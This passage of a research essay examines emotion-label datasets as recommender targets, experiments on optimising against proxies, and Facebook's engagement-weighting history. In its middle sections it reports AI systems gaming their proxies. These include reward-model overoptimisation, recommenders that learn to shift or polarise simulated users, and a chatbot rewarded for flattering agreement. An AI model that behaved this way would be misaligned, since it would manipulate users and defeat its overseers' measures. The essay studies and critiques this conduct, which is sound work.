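The VCE test is lenient. The model predicts a single emotion and scores a point if that emotion is among the three strongest in the annotators' answers. With 13 annotators, the third-strongest may reflect the answers of only two or three people. The fair baseline is 35.7 per cent, because amusement is so common that a program could score that much by always predicting it, without using the video. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training clips, so each doubling of the dataset increased accuracy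 by about the same amount.

The best model's success on V2V came mostly from earlier training on Kinetics, a dataset for recognising human actions. Without that training, it picked the more pleasant clip only 63.4 per cent of the time, which suggests that much of what makes a clip pleasant is what people are doing in it.

The ordering test is closer to what a recommender does, and the model did much worse on it. A list of four clips has three neighbouring pairs. If the model got each of those wrong 13.3 per cent of the time, its error rate on pairs in general, it would order at least 60 per cent of such lists correctly, however its mistakes were distributed. It ordered only 44.6 per cent of lists of three and four clips correctly, so the comparisons within lists must be harder than the average pair. Perhaps the clips in a list are closer together in pleasantness, as the top candidates for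 a feed would be.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how well the human emotion labels predict pleasantness without a video model. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) was right 51 per cent of the time when it used only the amount of joy annotators reported, and 89.6 per cent of the time when it used all 27 emotions. They conclude that the mere presence of positive emotions can't predict gradations of pleasantness, but their test doesn't fully support this, because joy is only one positive emotion. A video of a sleeping kitten may evoke a lot of adoration and calmness but hardly any joy. A score that added up the pleasant emotions and subtracted the unpleasant ones might have done much better than joy alone.

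The 89.6 per cent is probably inflated as well. For a large part of V2V, the team picked pairs whose human emotion labels were far apart but whose model-predicted labels were closer together. Such pairs are easy to separate using human labels but hard for a model that has learned to predict those labels. This may partly explain why adding VCE to the training hardly changed the results on V2V (the best model went from 86.7 to 86.4 per cent). In any case, a platform would rank new uploads by predicted labels, not human ones.

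### Scores since 2022

Scores on the original VCE test have risen slightly. *StimuVAR* (2024) presents a language model adapted to video that scored 73.5 per cent after training on VCE, compared with 73.3 per cent for a specialised model from 2023. It also reports that nine video-language models from 2023 and 2024, none of them trained on VCE, scored between 10.5 and 38.6 per cent. Only one of the nine did better than always answering "amusement".

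Two papers reuse the clips but change the labels and the scoring. *PI-MLLM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives each clip one emotion and requires an exact match. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (Zhang, Song et al., 2026) cuts 15,087 of the clips into segments and requires the right emotion at roughly the right time. The scores are therefore much lower, and the rows below cannot be compared with one another.

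| Test | What counts as correct | Best model without task training | Best model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VCE, human labels | One of the top three emotions | 38.6% | 73.5% |
| VCE clips with one new label each | The exact emotion | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| VCE clips in timed segments | The exact emotion and approximate timing | 17.9% | 28.6% |

Another problem is that AI models wrote most of the new labels. Qwen3-VL proposed the emotions for the segments, with each clip's top three VCE emotions as candidates. Another version of Qwen3-VL then got the best untrained score, perhaps partly because the two models are similar.

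*PI-MLLM* also introduces 12,000 clips of "oddly satisfying" activities such as slicing, crushing and pouring. One model described the video without sound, a second described the sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined the two descriptions into a final label. Five people then labelled 100 of the clips and agreed with the machine labels fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71. But when tested on the clips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 32.6 per cent of the labels it had helped to write. The StimuVAR model scored 34.3 per cent on the relabelled VCE clips but only 9.1 per cent on the satisfying ones. The different mix of emotions and the sound may explain some of that drop, but a recommender constantly has to rank new kinds of video, and a predictor that fails on a new genre would misrank all of it.

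None of the three papers tests the strongest models of 2026 on the original human labels, so the low scores for general-purpose models are weak evidence of what is possible now. The papers also don't report any scores on V2V's pleasantness rankings.

### What the annotators were asked

VCE workers reported how a video "makes you feel", while V2V workers had to say which video *other* workers would find most pleasant, and to use their own feeling only if they were uncertain. A V2V worker who loves spiders should therefore rank the spider video low. Asking about other workers makes it easier for eight or nine people to agree, but some of that agreement is about what people normally find pleasant, which a worker can know without feeling it.

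The V2V instructions also suggested that workers imagine standing next to the person filming and ask how they would feel there. This makes little difference for a video of a puppy, but a tornado filmed from a car is frightening to be near and may be thrilling to watch on a phone. Only the feeling of watching the video matters for recommendation.

VCE workers who picked "amusement" also had to pick another emotion, because the team reasoned that most internet videos are somewhat amusing. The rule discouraged lazy answers, but it also means that workers picked some second emotions only because the form required one. A model earns a point on the VCE test for naming such an emotion if that emotion reaches the top three.

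Each answer covers a whole clip, and V2V workers had explicit instructions to judge the clip overall rather than by how they felt halfway through. Feelings can change a lot even in 14 seconds. In *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, the average segment with a single dominant emotion lasts 5.8 seconds, and craving often changes to satisfaction, though these labels are a model's predictions of what a viewer would feel. Neither dataset has labels for how anyone felt an hour later.

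Some datasets label the emotions that characters express. For *VEATIC* (2023), annotators continuously rated a chosen character's emotions while watching video clips, and a system trained on such ratings can misjudge what the viewer feels. In one VCE clip, a man swings from a tree on a rope and crashes to the ground. A general-purpose model labelled the moment when he was lying there "relief", while the model that Zhang, Song and colleagues had trained on viewers' emotions labelled it "empathic pain". Two models built mainly to recognise characters' emotions scored 4.3 and 5.8 per cent on the timed segments, below every general-purpose model in the comparison, although difficulty with the timing explains part of this.

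The labels may not hold for other people. Mazeika and colleagues discourage deployment because culture and personality strongly influence emotional responses, and the datasets give a model no way to account for either. They note that reactions to political videos, for example, can vary considerably between populations. The choice of clips also limits the labels. A collection of short viral videos picked for their emotional force contains few of the lectures, news reports and family updates that fill a real feed, and those may be harder to tell apart by the feelings they evoke.

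The missing disputed pairs matter most for ranking, because a recommender has to order every pair of candidates, including those on which people's tastes are evenly divided. A V2V-trained model will still score such clips, although its training data contains no pairs that split the panel. Its 86.7 per cent accuracy applies to pairs on which at least eight people in nine agreed.

### Variety of feeling and disagreement between viewers

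Mazeika and colleagues also use VCE to measure each clip's emodiversity. The term comes from psychology, where it means the variety and relative abundance of the emotions a person experiences, and earlier research had linked it with lower levels of anxiety and depression. For a clip whose emotions have shares y₁, y₂ and so on, adding up to 1,

Emodiversity = exp(−Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ)

If a clip evokes three emotions with shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the sum inside the brackets is 1.04 and the emodiversity is 2.83. Three equally strong emotions would be slightly more varied and score exactly 3. Emodiversity can range from 1 to 27.

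The shares pool all the annotators, which hides how varied each person's emotions are. Suppose four people watch two clips. The first makes each of them feel half amusement, a quarter awe and a quarter sadness. The second makes two of them feel only amusement, one only awe and one only sadness. Both clips have an emodiversity of 2.83, but each viewer's individual emodiversity is 2.83 for the first clip and 1 for the second.

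The 1.04 in the brackets is the sum of the average variety in each viewer's own answers and the average distance between each viewer's answers and the pool, so anyone who has the individual answers can separate the two. The 1.04 comes entirely from variety within viewers' own answers for the first clip, and entirely from disagreement between viewers for the second.

A political clip that amused half its audience and enraged the other half would have a pooled emodiversity score of 2, the same as a bittersweet scene that left everyone equally amused and sad. A feed that ranked by this score would reward both equally. But the psychological research concerned variety in one person's emotional life, so it gives no reason to think that the political clip is good for anybody.

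The amusement rule can inflate the number further. If every annotator finds a clip only funny, each must still add a second emotion, and the slider for any emotion starts at 10. If half of them add interest, the other half add surprise and nobody moves a slider, the pooled shares are again 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The clip scores 2.83 although it evoked only amusement. If the annotators turn the second slider down to 1, the clip still scores about 1.4.

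VCE's sliders at least separate how strongly people felt an emotion from how many people felt it. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares AI models' ratings with human ratings from Cowen and Keltner's collection. Each human rating is the proportion of raters who reported an emotion, which the study treats as the emotion's intensity. By that measure, slight nervousness in every viewer would count as five times as intense as terror in one viewer out of five.

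### Viewers' faces and brain signals

All these labels depend on people describing their feelings, which takes time and isn't always reliable. *EEV* (2020), short for Evoked Expressions from Videos, instead uses "reaction videos" that people post of themselves watching something else. A recognition model checked the viewers' faces six times a second for 15 expressions, including amusement, contempt and surprise. This produced 36.7 million annotations on 23,574 videos without paying annotators. The researchers released only part of the dataset. They suggest that it could help recommenders cater to users.

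In a check on a separate set of faces, the recognition model agreed with the average human rating better than a single human rater did. This shows that the model recognizes expressions well, but not how well expressions reveal feelings. People who film their reactions also have an audience in mind, and Mazeika and colleagues classify the EEV labels as "performative expressions". In the dataset, practical jokes are among the top three themes for expressions of both elation and sadness, perhaps because some viewers who looked sad were crying with laughter.

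These expressions were hard to predict from the videos. The researchers' baseline model reached an average correlation of 0.139 with the recorded expressions, which accounts for about 2 per cent of their variation. The model dates from 2020, and a newer one would presumably do better. Sound alone predicted viewers' expressions slightly better than the picture alone (0.123 against 0.118), so the silent clips in VCE may leave out much of what moves people. The faces of people *in* the video were the least useful, with a correlation of 0.089, and adding them to sound and picture brought no improvement on average. Expressed emotion is evidently a poor guide to evoked emotion even when both are measured from facial expressions.

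*EEG-SVRec* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) labels videos with viewers' own ratings and includes brain recordings as an additional input for predicting those ratings. Thirty students browsed a real short-video app, where they could like a video or swipe it away, while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brains' electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. After each 15-minute session, they rated every video they had seen from 1 to 5 for valence, interest and four other qualities. The dataset covers 3,657 viewings.

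Each student rated the videos they had watched, so the data show how engagement signals relate to the same person's feelings. Liking a video had a correlation of 0.51 with its valence (how pleasant it felt) and 0.56 with its interest. Likes therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in valence, which makes them a useful but imperfect proxy. The share of a video that a student watched correlated most strongly with interest (0.52) and immersion (0.50). These figures come from ordinary browsing by 30 people and don't show whether the correlations would hold once a platform optimizes strongly for likes.

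The researchers then trained five kinds of recommendation model with and without the EEG data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. Without EEG, every model predicted likes better than valence; a typical model scored 0.73 for likes and 0.64 for valence. How pleasant a particular person will find a video is thus harder to predict than whether they will like it in the app, at least with so little data. Adding EEG raised the typical model's valence score to 0.66. Across all 35 comparisons of models and outcomes, EEG brought a statistically significant gain in 11 and lowered the score in six.

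Even the gains don't show that brain signals would help to choose a video, because each EEG recording was made while the user watched the video whose rating the model had to predict. A platform could use such data afterwards to learn what a user had enjoyed, but only if users wore a sensor cap.

Other researchers question whether self-reports should be the standard. For *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), a team showed AI models three clips at a time, asked which differed most from the others in emotional content, and compared the answers with brain scans of people watching the same clips. According to the paper's subtitle, a multimodal model captures the brain's "geometry of emotion" more accurately than human self-reports do. However, the team simulated people's choices from existing emotion ratings instead of giving people the same task, which weakens the comparison. A better match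 with brain activity also would not make a label a better measure of wellbeing, because someone would still have to decide which patterns of activity are good for people.

### From labels to a feed

The owner of a model trained on a panel's labels can use it for any purpose. A model that predicts evoked anger could help one platform show fewer videos that make people angry, and help another show more of them because anger brings comments. The platform that wants comments would not need to rank by emotion. It could add the predicted emotions as inputs to its existing model of clicks and comments, and the labels would then help it optimize for engagement, the target they were supposed to replace.

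Mazeika and colleagues oppose using emotion-prediction datasets for addictive recommendation or persuasion, and suggest monitoring the technology and considering regulation. They still hope the net effect will be good, partly because emotion prediction could counteract addictive, engagement-based recommendation. The concern about persuasion is plausible, since *AI-Empowered Persuasive Video Generation* (2021), a survey published before VCE, discusses using datasets of induced emotion to assess how a video affects its viewers.

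None of these papers reports a live feed ranked by annotated evoked emotion. Researchers have asked Twitter users how posts made them feel, but to audit a ranking. The VCE and V2V tests measure whether a model can reproduce labels on clips that nobody made or selected to score well, so they don't show how accurate the predicted labels would be under optimisation pressure.

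## Experiments that train systems against a proxy

To find out how a target behaves under optimisation pressure, researchers have to train a system against it and measure the goal separately during training. Doing this with real users is slow and could harm them, so the experiments below mostly use a simulated user or a second AI model instead.

### A reference score that peaks and then falls

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on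 those labels. They could then optimise a chatbot against a proxy as far as they liked and check the gold score at every stage without paying people to judge the answers.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins, much as a recommender picks from its candidates. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the chatbot step by step so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The researchers tracked the pressure with KL divergence, which expresses how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score R, counted from the original chatbot's average, follows

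R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the d of the peak, which is four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at the best of 32 answers, for instance, the best of about 60,000 by proxy score would on average be no better than an answer picked at random. Under the other formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

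One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, a fair answer with a gold score of 0.55, so results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely.

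Bell-curve noise alone would not make the gold score fall, so the OpenAI team attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, and training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference. (V2V has more than five times that many training pairs, though a threshold for text may not hold for video.) A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

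Because the gold model wrote the labels, the experiment isolates the gap between labels and a learned model's predictions of them. A feed ranked by predicted emotion has the same gap between the panel's labels and the model trained to imitate them. A feed ranked by predicted clicks has it too, but the platform would soon notice because real clicks would fall. The experiment does not test how far clicks or the panel's pleasure differ from the user's good. The OpenAI team acknowledges this limit and gives the example of labellers who choose an option that only looks like what they want.

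Collecting fresh labels is one way to reduce the gap that the experiment measures. If the developers retrain the proxy on them k times during optimization, the second formula predicts an extra gold score of βd ln k, provided that α and β stay constant. This is more practical for clicks than for panel labels, which cost money to renew.

Later work suggests that the curve does not depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, and uses GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a simpler curve. Correcting for answer length, a well-known loophole, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines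 how far developers should optimise, given the number of comparisons they have.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in a wide range of small artificial worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. In each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, some closer to the true reward than others. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The experiments yielded 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

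The rate depends on how the researchers drew their proxies, and it counts falls of any size, so it does not predict that one platform metric in five will backfire. Their explanation of the falls applies to platforms better than the percentage does.

Every possible policy can be represented as a point inside a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. A policy earns more of a reward the further it lies in that reward's direction. If the proxy points less than 90 degrees away from the true reward, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When it reaches a face, it can only move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization pressure grows. In a feed, the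 limited number of slots acts as a face. Once the system has removed all the filler, it can only add another post that draws comments by removing one that somebody valued.

The same picture gives a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ degrees, they should stop when a further change in policy raises the proxy at less than sin θ times the steepest possible rate. That threshold is half the steepest rate for an angle of 30 degrees and about a tenth for 6 degrees.

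In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the world. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within θ degrees of the proxy would start to fall, even though most would still be rising. If the designers underestimate θ, the rule may not prevent a fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expensive direct checks of the goal, such as expert judgment. For a feed, that might mean careful interviews with a few thousand users, which few teams would want to repeat for every launch.

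### Recommenders that change their simulated users

Karwowski and colleagues also report that the falls are less severe for short-sighted agents. Recommenders were traditionally short-sighted, picking whatever the user was most likely to enjoy next, but platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. A system that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing users as well as by serving them.

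*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees. Tastes near 80 and 270 degrees make a user's choices more predictable, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who hold them. After each batch of recommendations, users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their present ones.

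The researchers compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole run. They scored each user's choices by the user's taste at the time, their initial taste, and the taste they would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement (taste at the time) | Judged by initial taste | Judged by taste under a random feed |
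|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but the result would have had no value to the users as they originally were. The penalty, which adds the other two scores to the training objective with equal weight, reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent.

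Carroll and colleagues treat the sum of the three scores as a better stand-in for true value than any one of them, and the penalty raised the long-horizon system's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised system was trained on that sum, so the increase shows that the training worked and is only weak evidence that users are better off. The researchers don't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes from changing. Someone who comes to love opera through a music app would count as harmed if judged by their initial tastes.

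A platform can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model of the users on 7,500 recorded histories and repeated the experiment inside it. The learned model ranked the two long-horizon systems correctly and estimated a sum of 15.15 for the penalised one, close to the true 15.52. But its estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. A platform that used such a model as a safety check before launch could therefore underestimate the damage a system would do.

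Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain how a recommender can learn to change users' opinions even when that isn't part of its target. In their example, Alice and Bob both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but their next clicks depend on their hidden interests, which the recommendations can alter. Any system that plans ahead for clicks may therefore learn to get them by changing the user's opinions. In a simulation of political news, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, consistently learned to polarise users early on, because polarised users click on later recommendations more reliably. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that existing remedies do not prevent this and that safer systems would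 need a fundamentally different design.

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments are good evidence that a planning algorithm will find a way to manipulate users if one exists, but they don't measure how far a feed shifts real people's tastes and opinions.

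Both recommenders were trained to maximize engagement. Using emotion labels from a fixed panel would remove the incentive to change users, because the panel's labels don't change when the user does. But the incentive returns if the system predicts each user's own feelings. A long-horizon recommender rewarded for amusing users would score highest with users who laugh at anything, so it would be rewarded for making more users like that.

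### Chatbots rewarded for a simulated user's mood

The closest example of heavy optimization for an emotion target comes from chatbots. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort people. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in need of comfort, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated a score from 0 to 100 for how the user felt. The reward was the final score divided by 100. The target was therefore the emotion evoked in a simulated listener.

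The researchers trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. The average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Skill in mathematics, programming and following instructions hardly changed.

However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing. The 79.2 is a proxy score, and no separate measure tracks the goal. Results with a stricter simulated user and on a set of everyday conversations give some idea of how well the improvement generalizes.

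| Model | Emotional support | Emotional support, stricter user | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | – | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 79.2 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | – | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | – | 83.3 |

The drop to 59.6 proves little, because a stricter user would presumably give any model lower scores. The comparison with o3 is more informative. After training, the small model beats o3 by 16.5 points on the kind of conversation it trained on but trails o3 by 20.9 points on everyday chat. Its own chat score also rose, so some real skill carried over, but much of the gain seems specific to the target. Training on the stricter user did not solve this. The resulting model did worse than the original trained model on both versions of the test, even the strict one (44.7 against 59.6), perhaps because a reserved user gives a model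 too little feedback to learn from early in training.

Wang and colleagues believe that the model learned genuine empathy. They point out that it did not simply write longer replies, and that its use of "deep empathy" rose more than eightfold. But the deep-empathy strategies they list include agreeing with the user by disclosing something personal and telling the supporter's own story, and a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. Praise also became more frequent, while advice remained rare.

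The scenarios also leave room for flattery. In 66 of the 500, the simulated user believes that he or she did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. A chatbot that agrees earns a high score whether or not the user was to blame. A real person might feel better after such a conversation and go on to lose the friend in question. (Other scenarios have users who want help in reflecting on their own part, so the training does not reward agreement everywhere.)

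The researchers hope to avoid reward hacking because the simulator derives each score through explicit, repeatable reasoning. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, and a consistent error is easier to exploit than a random one. The researchers also cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire on relationships. That evidence describes the simulator before any model was trained to score well on it, and the gold-model experiment shows that a strong correlation can weaken under such training.

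A later system, *Echo-N1* (2025), uses learned models to score replies for empathy and for sounding human, then adds the two scores to get the reward. Its designers want the style to be captivating. Because the scores are simply added, more charm can make up for less empathy. The sum also reintroduces something close to an engagement target into a system meant to serve people's feelings.

### Documents rewritten to rank higher

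In all these experiments, the system being trained games the proxy. In *CHASE* (2026), Gao, Su and colleagues kept the ranker fixed and let the documents change, as documents do when creators learn what ranks well. The setting is AI-assisted search, where website owners already edit their pages so that chatbots will cite them. The documents came from retail, video games, books, the web, news and debate, with 20 queries per field and five to ten candidate documents per query.

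In each round, one language model ranks the documents for each query. A statistical model then finds which five of 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, best separate the top tenth from the rest. A second language model rewrites about 29 per cent of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the top ones on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts. A third language model scores the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and these scores are the goal measure. The simulation ran five times, with 20 rounds each time.

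The researchers then measured how strongly resemblance to the winners correlated with quality. The rank correlation fell in all six fields, by 0.018 to 0.107, with an average drop of 0.068. The starting values were already low, and in news the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.060.

Document quality did not clearly fall, and in retail it rose, but the winning features became a worse guide to it. This outcome is milder than that of the chatbot experiment, where the gold score fell. One likely reason is that the rewriting model was told to keep the facts, an instruction that a seller of dubious supplements would not be under. The model mostly followed it. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in only 3.4 per cent.

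To check that rewriting alone was not the cause, Gao and colleagues repeated the process with randomly chosen features as the target.

| Field | Change in correlation, winning features | Change in correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The comparison supports their explanation, but less strongly than it appears to in the table. The random runs for debate started from a correlation of 0.009, so there was little alignment to lose, and in news random rewriting produced about a third of the decline. The quality scores correlated fairly well with human ratings on a sample of documents (0.58), but a slight shift in which qualities the judge model scores highly could explain changes this small.

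CHASE ranked documents by a language model's assessment of them, so it tested neither clicks nor emotion labels as ranking targets. The most similar feed would be one ranked by a model's prediction of how viewers will feel, where content creators can work out from the rankings what the model rewards.

### Engagement and emotion under equal pressure

None of these experiments compares an engagement target with an emotion target. Carroll and colleagues measured engagement in units of simulated taste, and Wang and colleagues measured mood on a simulated user's scale, so a 31 per cent rise in engagement can't be compared with a 66-point rise in mood. There is also no obvious unit for optimisation pressure. In the OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and the team concluded that KL divergence can't be used to compare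 different optimisation methods.

A fair comparison would therefore test both targets with the same method on the same pool of videos. Researchers could rank the videos by predicted watch time and again by predicted evoked pleasantness, show viewers the top-ranked video out of 10, 100 and 10,000, and ask them the next day whether they were glad to have watched. The better target would be the one for which viewers' ratings kept rising up to a larger number of candidates. The test would not cover creators or changing tastes, which would need a longer experiment.

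Simulated viewers could not replace the real ones in the last step, because whoever programs them has to decide how a seventh hour of video affects them, and that decision would determine the result. A language model playing a viewer can produce reports of boredom or delight, but it does not lose sleep or regret the viewing the next day. Using a separate judge model helps only in part. Gao and colleagues chose a judge from a different company so that it would not favour writing from its own model family, but models from different companies may still favour the same kind of prose. A ranker that exploits such a shared preference will also score well with the judge.

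The researchers would also have to decide how much data to use for each target. The proxies in the OpenAI experiment were more robust when trained on more comparisons, and a large platform has far more clicks than anyone has emotion labels. A test with equal amounts of data would show which signal is better, while a test with the amounts platforms actually have would show which ranking works better today. Emotion labels could do better than clicks in the first test and worse in the second.

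## How platforms weighted engagement and what followed

Platforms have changed their ranking targets many times on live feeds, where creators adapt and users can leave. These changes show what happened when a company put a large weight on a particular signal, but none was a controlled comparison between engagement signals and emotion labels. The evidence comes from company announcements, leaked documents and, at X, published code. Companies tend to leave awkward motives and numbers out of their announcements, and leaked documents contain only what an employee wrote down and someone else chose to copy.

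### From clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube began to favour the videos people would watch for longest instead of those they were most likely to click. Suppose it shows two videos to 100 people each. The first has a misleading thumbnail, and 10 people click it and leave after half a minute. The second has an accurate title, and 4 people click it and stay for six minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the new ranking would favour the second because its total watch time is 24 minutes, compared with 5 for the first.

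Ranking by watch time rewards length, even when the extra length makes a video worse. If a creator pads a video so that its 4 viewers each wait eight minutes for the part they came for, the video gets 32 minutes of watch time. YouTube later added viewers' survey answers to its ranking targets.

Facebook also began to consider how long people spent on a story compared with others in their feed. Wang and Zhuo (2015), in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, explained on the company's site that people often don't want to like, comment on or share a post that matters to them. Within three years the company had decided that too much of the time people spent on stories was passive.

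### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed's goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, gave details but no weights in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The ranking would favour posts likely to start a back-and-forth discussion and would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

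Facebook's weights became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, copied internal documents and gave them to regulators and the press. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, described the point system behind the measure Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

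According to the documents, Facebook also had a motive that it left out of the announcement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the service. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers therefore look well founded, but the gap between 1 point and 30 points looks less so. According to a later memo described by Hagey and Horwitz, users likewise found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, but the harm from the weight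 on reshares and comments exceeded this benefit.

The change worked on the company's main measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but in tests in August 2018 the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily active people. That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had become worse.

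### Publishers and parties change their posts

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed article listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience.

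Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

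These accounts come from interested parties. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and politicians who turned nasty may want to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. The testimony is still fairly strong evidence that creators adapted, since it came from several countries and included admissions. It also matches what Immorlica and colleagues' model predicts when tricks take less effort than quality. It is harder to tell how much nastier the average feed became.

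In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Attention then turned to downstream MSI, a part of the formula that raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post because it was likely to start a quarrel among strangers.

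In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. An undated internal Facebook post proposed removing the term for all content, partly because the software that identifies civic posts missed many of them in high-risk countries. The team planned to judge the experiment by its effects on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on "core growth metrics like MSI".

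Zuckerberg applied the same standard to the wider change, which Anna Stepanov presented to him in April 2020. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was thus judging repairs to the ranking by a measure the ranking was built to raise. Any repair that removed quarrelsome comments would count as a loss, even if users didn't miss them. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

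### The weight on the "angry" reaction

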